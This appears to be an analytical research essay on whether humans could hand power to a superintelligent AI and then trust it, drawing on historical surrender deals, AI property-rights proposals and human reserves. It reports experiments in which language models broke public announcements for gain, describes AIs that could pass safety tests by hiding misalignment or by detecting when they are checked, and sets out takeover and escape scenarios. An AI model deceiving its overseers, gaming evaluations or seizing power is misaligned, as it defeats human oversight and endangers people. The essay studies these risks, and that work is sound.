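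Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with everything else he knew Amodei had said in public. Williams doesn't believe it, and thinks it's reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's essays and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Most of the remarks Axios collected do concern particular tasks, as Amodei said. The remark about distributing resources is harder to describe that way, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but Amodei offered it only as one possibility.

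Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should stay in charge, and all three run or help to run companies that are automating as much work as they can. In these statements, none of them explains how people would keep control of systems far more capable than they are. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, leaders could sincerely reject a handover and still bring about something like it, one useful task at a time. The writer Jack Despain Zhou describes two small surrenders of this kind in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026). In one, Zhou listened to a talk whose slides were full of words that Claude had evidently written. In the other, a friend spent a couple of days prompting an AI and set a world record for a computer-assisted run of a Pokémon game he had never run before.

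### Trust in place of a bargain

A deliberate handover to an AI that people believe is benevolent is the only one of the three routes they would choose, but it is not much like exile. A deposed ruler and his rival are enemies. Amin didn't have to think well of the men who had beaten him, because he had fled overseas. People who followed Alexander's fifth version would have no haven and no threat to fall back on, so they would rely entirely on the AI's good character. They would set their terms before it had any power, by training it to want the right things.

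A closer precedent is a monarch who abdicates in favor of a chosen heir. Emperor Charles V gave up his thrones in the 1550s and retired to a house beside a Spanish monastery. He was safe in his successor's kingdom because the successor was his son Philip, whom he had known for 28 years and had prepared to rule.

Nobody will have known a superintelligence for 28 years, and people will have to judge it largely by tests. Suppose they think there is an even chance that an AI is benevolent. A benevolent AI always passes the tests, and a malign one passes with probability m, by hiding what it is. After a pass, the chance that the AI is benevolent is

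1 / (1 + m).

If the tests catch nine malign AIs in ten, m is 0.1 and the chance rises to 91%. If they catch only two in ten, it rises to 56%. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Tests like that leave m close to 1, so people would learn little from running them.

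Good intentions might not be enough either. Kokotajlo compares the choice to hiring a chief executive for a charity. A candidate may be honest, obey the board and never scheme against it, yet have a different appetite for risk and run the charity in a way its founders would have hated. One reader of his post thought the harder requirements were that the AI be wise about questions whose answers nobody can check, and that it really try to get them right.

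Yet the same reader thought that handing off trust could well be sensible even if there was a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, because the alternatives might be worse. This is the dictator's calculation again, with humanity's other dangers in place of the rebel army. But the dictator's chance of safety depended on how far away he could get, while humanity's would depend on whether it had judged the AI correctly.

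### Could people take power back?

A mistaken handover would matter less if people could undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, people delegate safely all the time, because they can still change the goals, the rules and the person in charge.

An AI might also return power voluntarily. The blog post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might hand decisions back after achieving a few limited goals, or because they couldn't make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability. They might even discover that they were misaligned and be honest enough to step down. The post argues that a return of power is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions in the meantime. But stepping down after discovering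 misalignment would require an AI whose values were bad in general but good on this point, which seems unlikely.

In an emergency, Rome appointed a dictator with sweeping powers for up to six months, and for about three centuries the dictators gave those powers back. The other magistrates stayed in office throughout, and the soldiers were citizens who went home afterwards. By the time Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, his army was loyal to him personally, and the time limit no longer protected anyone.

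About one in nine of the exiled rulers whom Kubota and colleagues followed returned to power. Juan Perón of Argentina won the presidency in 1973, 18 years after a coup drove him out. The unions and party he had built were still there, and millions of Argentines still wanted him back. He could return because the country still depended on people who might obey him to keep it running.

After a handover, AI would hold the kinds of posts that Perón's supporters held, and people's own skills might fade. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew mishandled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. American regulators later urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. To keep a handover reversible, people would likewise have to practice running power grids, courts and armies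 themselves, for decades, while an AI did it better.

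## Why would an AI that had won keep its promises?

A deposed ruler needs the victor's promise most after leaving, when he can do least to enforce it. Human victors often keep such promises anyway. They may want the next ruler to believe a similar offer, expect to need mercy themselves one day, fear what other governments would do, or dislike breaking their word. An AI that had won might have none of these motives. People would have to judge how likely the AI was to keep its promise before giving anything up, because a handover is worth accepting only if that chance, h, is high enough.

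### What holds human victors to their word

When Robert E. Lee surrendered the main Confederate army in April 1865, General Ulysses Grant promised that the US authorities would leave Lee and his men alone if they went home and obeyed the law. Two months later a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted Lee for treason, and President Andrew Johnson wanted the case to go ahead. Grant threatened to resign, and Johnson gave way. Grant felt bound by his word, and he also argued that Lee's army would never have surrendered if it had expected trials.

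Politicians in unstable countries have a more selfish reason for mercy. For much of the twentieth century, Latin American governments let many defeated opponents leave the country through foreign embassies, partly because ministers might later need the same way out themselves. Peru's rulers kept the opposition leader Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre trapped in the Colombian embassy in Lima for five years, but they did not storm it, and in 1954 they let him go.

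Breaking a promise can also harm whoever breaks it. In 1814 Napoleon gave up his throne in return for the island of Elba and two million francs a year from the French treasury. The restored king, Louis XVIII, never paid. Napoleon ran short of money and heard rumors that his enemies would move him farther away. In March 1815 he landed in France with about 1,000 men, and within three weeks he had driven Louis out of Paris.

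In the earlier example, a victor who breaks the promise saves 1 unit, and a ruler's peaceful departure is worth 4. Let f be the chance that the victor will need another such deal, and s the chance that the breach would cost it that deal. Keeping the promise pays if

4fs > 1.

With f at 0.5 and s at 0.8, the left side is 1.6 and the victor should keep its word. If f falls to 0.1, the left side is only 0.32.

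### Who could punish an AI for a breach?

A good reputation helps an AI only if it will later need partners who can find out about a breach and withhold something in response. A single AI that had beaten every government and rival might expect to have no such partners, which would put f close to zero.

Economists know a smaller version of this problem from games with a fixed number of rounds. *SODE* (2026), a study of how language models behave in groups, notes that cooperation in these games often collapses near the end. Cheating in the last round can't hurt a player later because no rounds follow. Players who foresee this have less reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back toward the first round. A permanent handover to a single dominant AI would be its last round with humanity.

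People might try to keep a way to punish the AI, such as a hidden means of wrecking its chip factories. This could hold the AI to its word for a while, but it would also give the AI a strong reason to find and remove the threat. The Elba bargain worked partly because Napoleon could still do harm, and his enemies sent him to Saint Helena the second time for the same reason.

An AI would have more reason to keep its promises to humans if there were several AIs of similar strength. They might trade and rely on one another's promises, so an AI that killed people it had sworn to protect could find the others demanding payment in advance. But this works only if the others take a broken promise to humans as evidence about promises to AIs, and they might not, just as banks lend to farmers without asking how they treat their pigs. Copies of the same AI would be even less likely to penalize the breach,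 since they might all favor it.

Current models seem to make little use of reputation. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests ways of sustaining cooperation among language models, found that letting players see one another's records was much less effective than having the same players meet repeatedly. Models defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. If future AIs were like this, they might punish a traitor, but an AI would gain little by building a good reputation.

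Other AIs could also act as guarantors, as Saudi Arabia did for Amin. But a guarantor may punish a breach without preventing it. In 1839 the European powers promised to respect Belgium's neutrality, and when Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war. Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years. If AIs fought over humanity with far more destructive weapons, humans might not survive the war.

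### Would AIs respect our property to protect their own?

Some writers think law could give AIs a reason to leave us alone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law puts humans and capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by striking first, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. The law treats an AI as something its owner may switch off, so an AI with goals of its own gains little by behaving well.

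One proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. An AI might then trade a cancer treatment for computing power, and each such trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Suppose that trade with humans is worth 3 units a year to an AI, and that seizing everything would bring it a one-time gain of 50. If the AI doesn't mind waiting, it gains more from peace as long as it expects at least 17 more years of trade.

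This could make the early years safer, when AIs still need people to run data centers and power stations. But the 3 units would shrink as machines took over that work, until people's land was worth more than trade with them. Yudkowsky gives the example of European settlers in the Americas.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett also favors letting AIs own property, make contracts and bring legal claims. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 for giving AIs a stake in existing institutions, and compared future humans to pensioners supported by younger workers. But workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. AIs would not have that reason to support humans, because no AI expects to become human.

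Guive Assadi answers that in his essay *The case for AI property rights*, which does not assume that AIs will need human labor. He argues that people could live entirely on rents and dividends, and that AIs would still leave their property alone because taking it would make everyone else's less secure. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, defended the idea at length in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

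Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where he estimates that all property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, seize that property and divide it among themselves, and Alaskans couldn't stop them by force. He thinks they hold back because people in each state would then wonder whether theirs was next, and people who expect to lose their property have less reason to work or invest. He also cites Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though a civil war also contributed.

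Filan objected that Alaskans work, while the humans in Assadi's future would produce nothing, so AIs could take property only from the useless without discouraging anyone from working. Assadi replied that useful AIs would not stay useful. In a world with humans at the bottom and three grades of AI above them, the weakest grade of AI still has jobs but will be obsolete once better models arrive. By then it will have savings, so it has good reason to oppose a rule that lets the strong take whatever the obsolete own.

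Even an AI that was sure it would remain the strongest might hesitate if weaker AIs did 40% of the work and would respond to the seizure by striking or demanding higher wages. Filan suggested that the strongest AI could kill the weaker ones and run copies of itself on their computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, which is harder to do with land.

The size of humanity's holdings matters too. Let x be the share of all property that humans own, and suppose that AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's holdings grow by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If the seizure also raises an AI's chance of losing everything later by d, the AI comes out behind when

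(1 − d) / (1 − x) < 1,

which means when d is greater than x. A reader of Salib and Goldstein's abstract asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, and Assadi himself expects them to own most of it. On this arithmetic, that would make people safer. If humans held a thousandth of all property, an AI would leave it alone as soon as the theft added more than one in a thousand to its own risk.

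### Rules that leave humans out

Whether AIs would keep their promises then depends on whether robbing humans would put AIs at risk. Under English common law, a wife's money and movable goods became her husband's when they married, and Parliament did not fully end this until 1882. England's property system was one of the most secure in the world throughout. Men invested and traded without fearing the rule because it could not apply to them. The boundary between humans and AIs could be just as clear. AIs that feared becoming obsolete could also write a rule that protected only retired AIs.

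AIs might be well placed to write such a rule. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts as people do, and will eventually write, interpret and enforce the law where they take on those jobs. A seizure of human property could then be legal, which would make it less alarming to other owners.

Assadi's best reply is that property rights don't require equal understanding. A man selling ice cream on a beach may have no idea how Amazon runs its warehouses or finances, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. People could likewise keep the simple rights they understand while AIs used more complicated arrangements among themselves. But the ice cream seller is protected by courts and police that neither he nor Amazon runs.

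Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that there would be a society of AIs. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, they suggest that one AI might get far enough ahead to control the world, or that several might avoid wasteful competition by merging their minds or building a single successor to pursue all their goals. Assadi accepts that his proposal fails if one AI can do everything it needs by itself. He puts the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5–10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

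Even a lasting society of AIs might not hold. Filan imagined that each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to seize human property, and that others would follow once one had succeeded. If there were 100 such AIs, acting independently, the chance that at least one tried would be

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs would police one another. They might, since an AI that grew richer by theft would also threaten the others. But counting on this would be unwise without knowing how many AIs there would be and what they wanted.

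### Would an AI worry about its own successors?

An AI that had replaced humanity might be replaced in turn, so it might keep its promises in the hope that its successor would follow its example. Human rulers have also worried about the precedents they set. Mary, Queen of Scots, fled to England in 1568 after losing her throne. Elizabeth I kept her prisoner for almost 19 years and was very reluctant to execute her, partly because trying one anointed queen implied that other monarchs could be tried. But after several plots against Elizabeth's own life, the more urgent danger outweighed this worry, and she signed Mary's death warrant. Her worry proved justified in 1649, when Parliament executed Mary's grandson, Charles I.

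Some people have written to future AIs to make this case, hoping the text will end up in the AIs' training data. Chakrabarti (2025) updated a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström and two others that asks a future AI to spare humanity. The letter assumes the AI neither loves nor hates people, so it appeals mostly to the AI's interests. For example, the AI may one day send copies or other agents to distant stars, where the speed of light prevents close control. If their goals drifted, they might become a threat. An AI that had spared its own makers would have helped create a norm that protected it.

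A superintelligence could probably protect itself better by designing its agents to be loyal than by setting them a good example. The example would matter most if it couldn't reliably make them loyal, as people can't now. Even then, an agent strong enough to overthrow its maker would need a reason to follow the example. It might do so if it expected a successor of its own, but an AI that believed it was the last in the line would have no such reason, like a player in the last round of a repeated game.

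The letter also warns that stronger beings might judge the AI by its treatment of humans. They could be aliens, a hidden rival that is loyal to people, or the designers of a computer simulation in which the AI is being tested without knowing it. Because sparing humanity is so cheap, even a remote possibility might seem to be enough. Suppose that it costs a billionth of the AI's resources. Suppose also that there is one chance in a million of such a judge, whose approval would be worth a tenth of everything the AI has. The expected benefit is

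10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷,

or 100 times the cost.

But the AI can just as easily imagine other judges. One might reward ruthless efficiency, and another might want the Solar System full of gold obelisks. Assadi made a similar objection to bargaining with beings we know nothing about, because anyone can invent another being with the opposite wishes. Filan replied that some beings are more likely than others. Many civilizations may have evolved roughly as ours did, and few would have reason to punish kindness. That reply is fair and leaves the AI a small motive for mercy, but we have no reliable way to tell whether that motive would be large enough.

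Soares expects a superintelligence to recognize that it is in the real world. Its makers could give a simulation only a small part of their computing power, so an AI with vastly more than that would have good evidence that it wasn't in a simulation of theirs. It could still be in one run by beings much more powerful than us, but they would have no obvious reason to care about our survival in particular. An AI that behaved well only because it might be in a test would also have less reason to do so as its victory became more certain.

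People can set this kind of example themselves. Filan pointed out that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, although they have thought more than almost anybody about how a stronger mind might treat a weaker one. Assadi replied that most of humanity has never considered the matter, and that animals don't respect one another's lives either, but he said he might think again about being vegetarian.

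### The hitchhiker who has to be honest

A puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit offers a reason to keep promises even when you won't need anyone's cooperation later. A selfish traveler is stranded in a desert without money. A driver offers a ride for $1,000, payable in town, but is very good at reading faces and will leave behind anyone who doesn't mean to pay. The traveler gains nothing by paying once in town, but a traveler who would refuse to pay then is likely to be left in the desert to die.

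Suppose that the ride is worth $1,000,000 to the traveler, and that the driver picks up 90% of honest travelers and 10% of dishonest ones. Being honest is then worth

0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100,

and being dishonest is worth $100,000. More generally, let k be the chance that the driver picks up an honest traveler, b the chance for a dishonest one, V the value of the ride and P its price. Honesty pays if

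k / b > V / (V − P).

In this example the right side is about 1.001, so the driver only needs to be slightly better than chance at spotting liars.

An AI that wants power is like the traveler, and humanity is like the driver. If people could tell which AIs would keep their promises, and gave power only to those, an AI would have a strong reason to become trustworthy. It would give up very little compared with what it gained. Some decision theorists argue that an ideal agent would honor the deal even after it had won, because people would not have given it power unless they expected it to.

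Soares objected in 2022 that people are not good enough at reading AIs for this to work. He accepts that a sufficiently rational AI would pay if the driver's choice depended on whether it would. But if people can't distinguish an honest AI from a treacherous one that acts the same way, k and b are equal, and the treacherous AI does better by exactly the amount it promised. A company might also release its AI because a competitor was a few months behind, not because the AI was honest.

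People wouldn't need good judgment for k to slightly exceed b on average. Soares answers that a superintelligence wouldn't rely on the average, because after winning it could examine exactly what its makers had checked and work out whether they would have noticed if it had been lying. He thinks it could become extremely sure that they wouldn't have. To justify keeping even one star system for itself, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources it could reach, the AI would need evidence about as strong as 80 coin tosses all landing heads. A mind that could use a star's worth of energy on the question might reach that confidence, even though people find it absurd.

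An AI that would keep its word has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but a dishonest one has an even stronger reason to appear easy to read, since it would gain power without keeping its side of the bargain. Soares adds that anyone able to detect the deception would understand AI well enough to build one that wanted to help people without a bargain.

He may have concluded that too quickly. Detecting that an AI plans to break a promise could be easier than giving it good values in general. But people would also need to check that the AI understood the words in its promise, such as "safe" and "free", as they did. Researchers currently have trouble with much simpler checks, including the tests for misalignment that Pistillo and colleagues describe.

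### Could training make an AI honest for its own sake?

The hitchhiker's problem disappears if the traveler would pay anyway. An AI that valued its word as Grant valued his would keep its promises without needing a witness, successor or judge. It wouldn't have to value honesty very highly, because keeping a promise to spare humanity would take such a small share of its resources. This resembles Christiano's argument about slight concern for humans. Relying on a promise may have an advantage, though, because an honest AI could follow the promise's terms without needing its own theory of what is good for people.

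The people drafting the terms would have to word them carefully, though. The conqueror Timur is said to have promised the garrison of Sivas in 1400 that he would shed no blood if it surrendered, and then to have buried the soldiers alive. An AI that followed only the letter of a promise to keep people alive might put all eight billion of them in cold storage. To follow the spirit of the promise, it would have to understand and respect what people had meant, and getting it to do that would involve much of the same difficulty as making it kind.

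Training also rewards what developers can observe. If they reward a model whenever it appears honest, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to tell when somebody is checking. Assadi thinks Anthropic's Claude already loves humans, and takes this as evidence that developers know how to produce such an attitude. Filan wasn't sure that Claude's attitude was much evidence about other companies' models, or about much more capable ones.

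Assadi himself expects values to drift as AIs build and copy new AIs, which is one reason he wants property rights as well. A promise to humanity would have to bind all those later versions. People don't always feel bound by their predecessors' promises, and courts have struck down amnesties. An honest AI might decide that a promise didn't count because an older model made it, or because it was made under threat of deletion.

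*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI ownership of its weights and of the computers it needs to exist, as secure as a person's right to their own body. To explain why the AI would then remain loyal, the paper argues in part that AIs, as free agents, could choose to preserve what had become part of their identity. That may be true of some AIs, but it makes the arrangement depend on their character, since the law would already have given them what they wanted.

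### How well do language models keep promises now?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine AI models kept their word in six standard games with three to five players. Each model was told what it and the others had publicly announced, then chose its move in private. In one game, players fishing a lake could announce a small catch and take a larger one. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

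On average, the models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. Another model graded the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and found that in most cases it showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

This is the closest the games come to an unenforceable promise, since each was played once and the rules included no penalty. It is still weak evidence about the models' honesty, because the experimenters assigned the announcements and the models had not made any promises themselves. The models were also told to maximize their own payout, so going against an announcement was more like bluffing in poker than lying.

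In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played each game for 10 rounds. In every round, each model made a private plan, wrote its own announcement of the move it would make, and then chose a move. The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination of game and group. How often a model made the move it had announced depended heavily on the game.

| Model | Game with fewer broken announcements | Game with more |
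|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so misleading the others tends to hurt the player who does it. The Diner's Dilemma gives players more reason to deceive. Five diners split a bill equally, and each gets 3 points if they all order the cheap dish. A diner who secretly switches to the expensive one gets 6.8, but if all five switch, each gets only 2.

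Groups of Claude models all broke their announcements in the first round of this game. In the second round only 6% did, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. The models seem to have learned from the consequences, although the researchers warn that the change may reflect the wording of the prompts. If the models did learn to be honest this way, that isn't reassuring about an AI that has won, because it would no longer face the consequences that the models learned from.

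Honesty also didn't make the models generous. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, most of them began by saying they would order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they said they would order the expensive dish, and they did. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their scores stayed at 2. An AI could likewise say truthfully that it doesn't intend to spare anyone.

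Trusting players did badly. A single Llama model playing with four Claude models tended to act on their announcements and order the cheap dish. It averaged 0.02 points a round, compared with 2.62 for each Claude. The gap lasted all 10 rounds, so Llama didn't learn to protect itself, and humanity would have fewer chances to learn than Llama did.

Some models behave better in other games. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), models decided how much to contribute to a common fund. With no communication or manager, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. Qwen also made 143 explicit promises across the experiments and broke 13.3% of them, roughly ten times the rate of any other model. Qwen's rate is still far below those that Shi and colleagues found, which suggests that the setup matters as much as the model.

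Better reasoning may not make an AI more likely to keep its promises. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation in similar games, while older kinds of models did better. Thinking more carefully about one's own interests seems, at least sometimes, to make it easier to see when cheating is advantageous.

None of these models had anything real to gain, and all of them ran on computers that people could switch off. Experimenters can tell a model that it has won and that nobody can harm it, but a capable model may suspect a test, and a less capable one may just be acting out a story. We can't infer from either reaction how a superintelligence would behave once it knew it was safe.

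In the board game Diplomacy, a model can at least start to win. Players negotiate in private, promise one another support and then move their armies at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises that models made over eight games each, and found that the ones they broke most often were promises to support another player or join an attack. As models gained the upper hand, they increasingly saw every other player as an enemy. The rules encourage this, because only one player can conquer the board. A superintelligence would not be bound by such a rule, so whether it treated us as opponents would depend on what it wanted.

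## What reserves for humans have been proposed, and what would each need?

If people can't get beyond a superintelligence's reach, they would have to live in a place it left alone even though it could enter. Writers have described such reserves since at least the early 1990s.

A reserve could come about in three ways. Before AI has any power, developers could build it to respect a reserve. People could bargain for one while they still have something to trade. Or an AI that had already taken control could keep some people for reasons of its own. Only the bargain resembles a deposed ruler's exile, and none of the main proposals relies mostly on bargaining.

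### A retirement home the size of Earth

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to match people's general abilities by about 2040 and then take over nearly all productive work. He thought people would live on pensions funded by taxes on robot-run companies, with governments gradually lowering the retirement age toward birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

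In one proposal, people keep control through the vote, which robots never get. Voters set taxes and decide what companies want. Each company's software has something like the whole of corporate law built into its motives, including human rights and antitrust rules, so a well-made company would not want to cheat and would be "happy to die" to stay legal. "Police" clauses make companies act together against any company that goes wrong, by refusing to deal with it or by using force. Antitrust clauses make companies that grow too large split into competing parts.

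Moravec also moves the most dangerous work off Earth. High taxes on large, risky plants push companies' research out to the asteroids. People may improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits, but anyone who wants to become a robot has to leave. Emigrants lose the vote, their pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they get enough money to set up a homestead in space, and nobody on Earth interferes with them again.

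The danger comes from these emigrants, whom Moravec calls "Exes" and who have no built-in laws. Research divisions in space also become Exes if their parent companies fail. They start out with the laws but keep redesigning themselves with no voters to guide them. Exes grow quickly and absorb neighbors that fall behind, and Moravec thought people who left Earth late might routinely be absorbed this way. He suggested extending the police clauses to planetary defense. But the companies defending Earth would be taxed and regulated, unlike the Exes.

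Moravec doesn't seem to have expected the defense to hold. In a passage from a 1995 interview (Platt, in *Superhumanism*), archived by Elon University, he describes the orphaned divisions as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". A summary of the interview says the civilization in space would eventually subsume Earth. Moravec considered this desirable as well as inevitable. He intended his reserve as a pleasant but temporary last stage for unmodified humans.

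### One ten-thousandth of everything

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worry about what people might owe to AIs. They argue that some digital minds could be conscious and could get far more well-being than people from the same resources. Such minds might think thousands of times faster, live on much less energy, or feel pleasures that no human brain can. A policy of sending resources wherever they do the most good might then leave people with nothing.

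Even equal treatment could ruin people, because software is so easy to copy. Suppose a government pays eight billion people a basic income of $100,000 a year each, or $800 trillion in all, and a person needs $1,000 a year to survive. If digital minds also qualify for an equal share of that total, each share falls below $1,000 once there are more than 800 billion recipients. A population of one billion digital minds that doubled every month would outnumber people in the fourth month, which would give them a majority if they could vote. The total number of recipients would pass 800 billion in the tenth month.

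A fixed share avoids this because it doesn't depend on how many digital minds there are. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total well-being should find the split about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. They think an ordinary person might find the split more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make total resources so much larger. If those resources were the Sun's output, humanity's share would be over 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

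This is a compromise between moral views that people hold now rather than a bargain between humans and AIs, since the digital minds don't exist yet and have no say in it. To protect the arrangement, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that have good lives, want to uphold it, and design later generations to want the same.

They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer a mind's consent in this way, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered obedient children. They answer that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. A digital mind might also hold this preference without inner conflict. They note that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But Parliament could abolish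 the monarchy by passing a law, so the Royal Family's position depends on the majority's continued support.

The digital majority would have to last too. Suppose that 90% of the minds support the arrangement at first, and that support falls by 1% with each generation. After n generations it is

0.9 × 0.99ⁿ,

which drops below half in the 59th. If a new generation appeared every month, that would take less than five years. Exact copying would prevent the drift, but minds that compete with one another have a reason to keep changing.

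### Zones, a zoo and an empty Solar System

The physicist Max Tegmark described two very different reserves in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In one, people, machines and mixtures of the two live in peace because they respect one another's property. Robots run some parts of Earth, and other parts are open to everyone. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and any machine with human-level intelligence or above. Residents of these zones live much as people do today, but with less disease and more money, and they can move to a mixed zone if they want to be enhanced.

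In the other, an all-powerful AI keeps some people much as a zoo keeps pandas, because they are interesting and use few of its resources. Tegmark points out that people design zoos more for human enjoyment than for the pandas' happiness, so he expects the humans' lives to be less fulfilling than they could be.

*Cosmists and Terrans in Space*, an article in the online magazine Mindplex, instead has most of the AIs eventually move to the stars and leave the Solar System to unmodified humans. The AIs keep a kind of embassy there and invite anyone who wants to follow them to come as an upload, a digital copy of the person's mind. The article bases this hope partly on an analogy with the bacteria in our bodies, which we have room for and need. But gut bacteria help us digest food and make vitamins, while a superintelligence may not need anything from us.

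### What *AI 2040* sets aside

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a year-by-year story, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. By 2036 in the story, the world has three kinds of territory. Robots run vast mines and factories in industrial zones, and some people live in arcologies, enormous towers surrounded by nature. "Historic & Nature Preserves" cover the other 99% of the world, and Paris and Yosemite, which are among them, look much as they did in 2025.

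Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Governments would confine AI-driven growth to zones that all of them monitor, so that nobody could secretly use it to make weapons. Everybody would receive a dividend, rising from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

At this stage people, not an AI, are still in charge, and they are keeping their own industry out of most of the world. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay on the plan, asks who would choose the land for factories and what would happen to people who refused to move. It adds that old buildings decay and parks need wardens, so somebody would have to look after nearly the whole world. Natural reserves now cover about 18% of the world. One reader replied that an early superintelligence would need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably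 far less, so land wouldn't be scarce while people still made the decisions.

That changes around 2040. Once people are very sure that AIs are aligned, meaning that they want what people would want them to want, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". The AIs get final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and humans keep the "policy layer". A president still makes daily decisions, but an AI refuses to launch missiles if somebody attempts a coup. From then on, the preserves depend on the AIs' goodwill. A co-author of the plan, answering comments on *AI 2040*, thought that by then people should mostly be handing the remaining problems to AIs. He accepted that it might be very difficult to make AIs wise enough for this.

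The story's epilogue gives people universal rights and sellable claims on resources in space. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the rich would buy up the galaxies, just as a few people gained control of Russian industry after ordinary citizens sold their privatization vouchers cheaply in the 1990s. In the very long run, lifespan depends on energy, so the owner of 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. The essay suggests banning sales, or leaving most of space for later generations to allocate. *On Owning Galaxies* objects more fundamentally that even an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth it found.

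The proposals differ most in who does the enforcing.

| Reserve | Who grants it | What it contains | Who enforces it | May people leave? | May they build AI inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement on Earth (1993) | Human voters | Earth and a pension | Robot companies with built-in laws | Yes, but those who become robots lose their rights | Only within limits on robot technology |
| Human-only zones (2017) | Owners who respect one another's property | Parts of Earth | Humans and machines | Yes | Nothing at human level or above |
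| Zoo (2017) | The AI | Whatever the AI provides | The AI | No | Only if the AI lets them |
| Fixed share (2020) | The designers of the first digital minds | 0.01% of all resources | A supermajority of digital minds | No rule given | Perhaps, with limits on how fast minds multiply |
| *AI 2040* (2026) | Governments, then aligned AIs | Preserves, a dividend and claims on space | Inspectors, then AIs | Yes | Only under monitoring |
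| Solar System without AIs | AIs that have left | The Solar System | Nobody named | Yes, as uploads | No rule given |

### Built in, bargained for or kept

Moravec's retirement, the fixed share and the later years of *AI 2040* all depend on people building AI that wants to protect the reserve. They therefore require a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Developers would have to describe the reserve correctly, train the AI to care about it, check that the training had worked, and make sure the AI's successors cared too. Moravec expected his companies to find "creative interpretations" of their laws and allowed a period of tuning to fix them. People can make such fixes only while the AI still accepts corrections.

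Teaching an AI to protect a reserve for humans might not be much easier than teaching it human values in general. "Stay out of this territory" is a short instruction, and people could see whether machines had crossed the boundary. But an AI could obey it and still block the sunlight with its solar collectors, or accidentally knock an asteroid toward Earth. Developers would have to add rules about light, heat and orbits, and about messages that might persuade everyone to leave. They would end up describing much of what people need to live well.

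If the developers succeed in making the AI want what people would have asked for, people don't need to bargain with it. With this approach, the chance of honoring, h, is the chance that the developers succeed. A ruler has to bargain because he can't choose what his enemies want.

Tegmark's human-only zones could be the result of a bargain if the machines had goals of their own and respected the boundaries in return for peace or trade. Plan A also leaves some room for bargaining. According to Alexander, if an AI escaped or came close to escaping, people would be prepared to trade with it instead of treating it as a complete enemy. They might offer it secure computers of its own, which would be a reserve for an AI in a world run by humans.

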